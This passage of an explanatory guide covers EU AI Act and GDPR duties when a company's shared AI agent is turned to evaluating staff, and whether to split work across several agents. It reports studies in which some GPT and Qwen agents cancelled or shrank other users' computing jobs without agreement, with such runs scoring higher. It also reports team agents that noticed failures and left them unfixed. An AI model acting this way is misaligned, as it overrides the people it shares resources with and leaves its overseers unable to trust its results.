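The GDPR applies in the same way if someone in personnel counts the tickets in a spreadsheet. The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what an AI system is for. These are heavy for high-risk systems, which include systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. Most of them fall on the *provider*, normally the company that developed the system. But under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider, and must manage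 the system's risks, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it conforms to the Act.

Even a count of closed tickets could be high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow procedural tasks, but not systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. Personnel could therefore make the company a provider by adding one instruction in a chat channel. The original vendor would normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

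These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as staff evaluation and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If personnel made its request in December 2026, the company would have about a year before Article 25 applied, but it would have to comply with the GDPR immediately.

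The AI Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. This exemption may be hard to apply to an agent that changes one instruction at a time. A dated charter and a record of each approved mandate would at least let the company show when the new purpose began.

### One agent or several?

If the personnel team meets the conditions and asks again, the company could build a separate agent for staff figures. Separate agents keep their data and instructions apart, but they have to coordinate, and two studies show that this coordination can fail badly.

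Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something limited: a computing budget shared by researchers, a software release queue shared by programmers, a clinic's calendar shared by patients, or an order or booking shared by a group of friends or travellers. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models. The table shows results for two of the models when the agents in a team could communicate.

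| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software releases, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests had safety implications, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

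With a shared computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the agent that completed the booking had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its input by the time it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without agreement, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher, so a company can't judge from a high total score whether its agents respected each team's work.

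Better rules closed many of the gaps. When the researchers told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95% of cases, more than the single agent did. For group bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. With this software, 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Using several agents therefore doesn't mean a task will fail, but somebody has to design how they work together, and the right fix differed between settings.

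Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of nine agents that shared a goal. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

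The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases, down 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the drop was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

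The main explanation for the sepsis results is that each agent kept to its own part. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or fix a failure they had noticed. Whether any agent tested, noticed or tried to fix a problem accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. Both percentages are statistical associations, because the researchers didn't control which runs included a test or a fix. All the models came from Anthropic.

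Neither study tested splitting an existing shared agent. In *Worse Together*, each agent represented one person who wanted part of the same resource, and in *Aligning AI Teams*, each agent built one part of the same product. A company would more likely split an agent by job, such as summarizing bugs and compiling staff figures, which don't depend on each other. The studies are good evidence against dividing work that must produce one joint result, but they provide little evidence about dividing separate jobs like these.

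They also don't measure what a company would gain from splitting an agent. The single agent in *Worse Together* did well partly because it saw every user's request. That helps with a clinic's calendar, but an agent that serves both engineering and personnel teams would see information that one team should keep from the other. The gains Fan and colleagues got from separating users' conversations are more relevant to that case.

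Anthropic says its own teams divide work among agents by role. One agent might analyse a project's data, another might enforce its design standard and a third might summarise research. When a project grows more complex, a team adds an agent for the new area, such as managing software releases. But Anthropic prefers a single shared agent for tracking metrics, because it does the job once and everyone sees the same numbers. These examples come from a vendor and include no comparison with teams that organised the work differently.

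### When to split

The following questions can help a company decide.

| Question | Reason for a separate agent | Reason to keep one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people it serves have opposed interests? | One group uses the data to judge or bargain with another | They want the same result |
| Who may see the data? | The new use needs records that most current users can't open | Current users may already see everything it needs |
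| Where do the results go? | Confidential material could reach outsiders | The results stay with people who may see the material |
| Does the work end in one result? | Each team gets its own result | Several teams' rules apply to the same email, booking or budget |
| Might the company need to stop only one use? | One use is risky and others depend on the agent | The uses make sense only together |
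| Do different legal duties apply? | The new use could be high-risk under the AI Act | The same rules cover everything |

A new use justifies a separate agent if the teams involved have opposed interests in the same confidential data, even if everything else favours using one agent. Convenience for a single team usually doesn't justify a separate agent, because each additional agent needs its own charter, owner and tests. If nobody will own the new agent, the company should refuse the use instead of giving it to the existing agent.

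In the invented example, these questions suggest three agents: one that summarises bugs for engineering, one that drafts replies to customers and, if personnel gets its approval, one for staff figures. Support, sales and legal should keep sharing the second agent, since all their rules apply to the same emails. Giving each of those teams its own agent would recreate the problems described in *Worse Together*, because three agents would have to agree on one reply.

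After the split, the reply agent has four mandates and the other agents have one each. The reply agent therefore combines six pairs of mandates instead of the original fifteen. The other nine pairs matter only where the agents exchange information or affect the same people, so the owners can concentrate on a few links. For example, the reply agent could receive a short description of each fault without the engineers' remarks.

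Separate agents each need their own accounts, memory and instructions, because two agents that share a login can still reach each other's data. The company should also start the new agent with an empty list of instructions instead of copying the old agent's, and put software checks on the links between agents. The failed bookings show why those checks are needed. If legal changes its limits, the software should block new replies until the reply agent has loaded the current version, rather than just send the agent a message. Someone also has to be responsible for the three agents together, or each owner may assume that a problem between agents belongs to somebody else.

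Even if a fully separate agent handled the new use, engineers would still have a reason to inflate their ticket counts. The company can remove that reason only by choosing a better measure or refusing the request.
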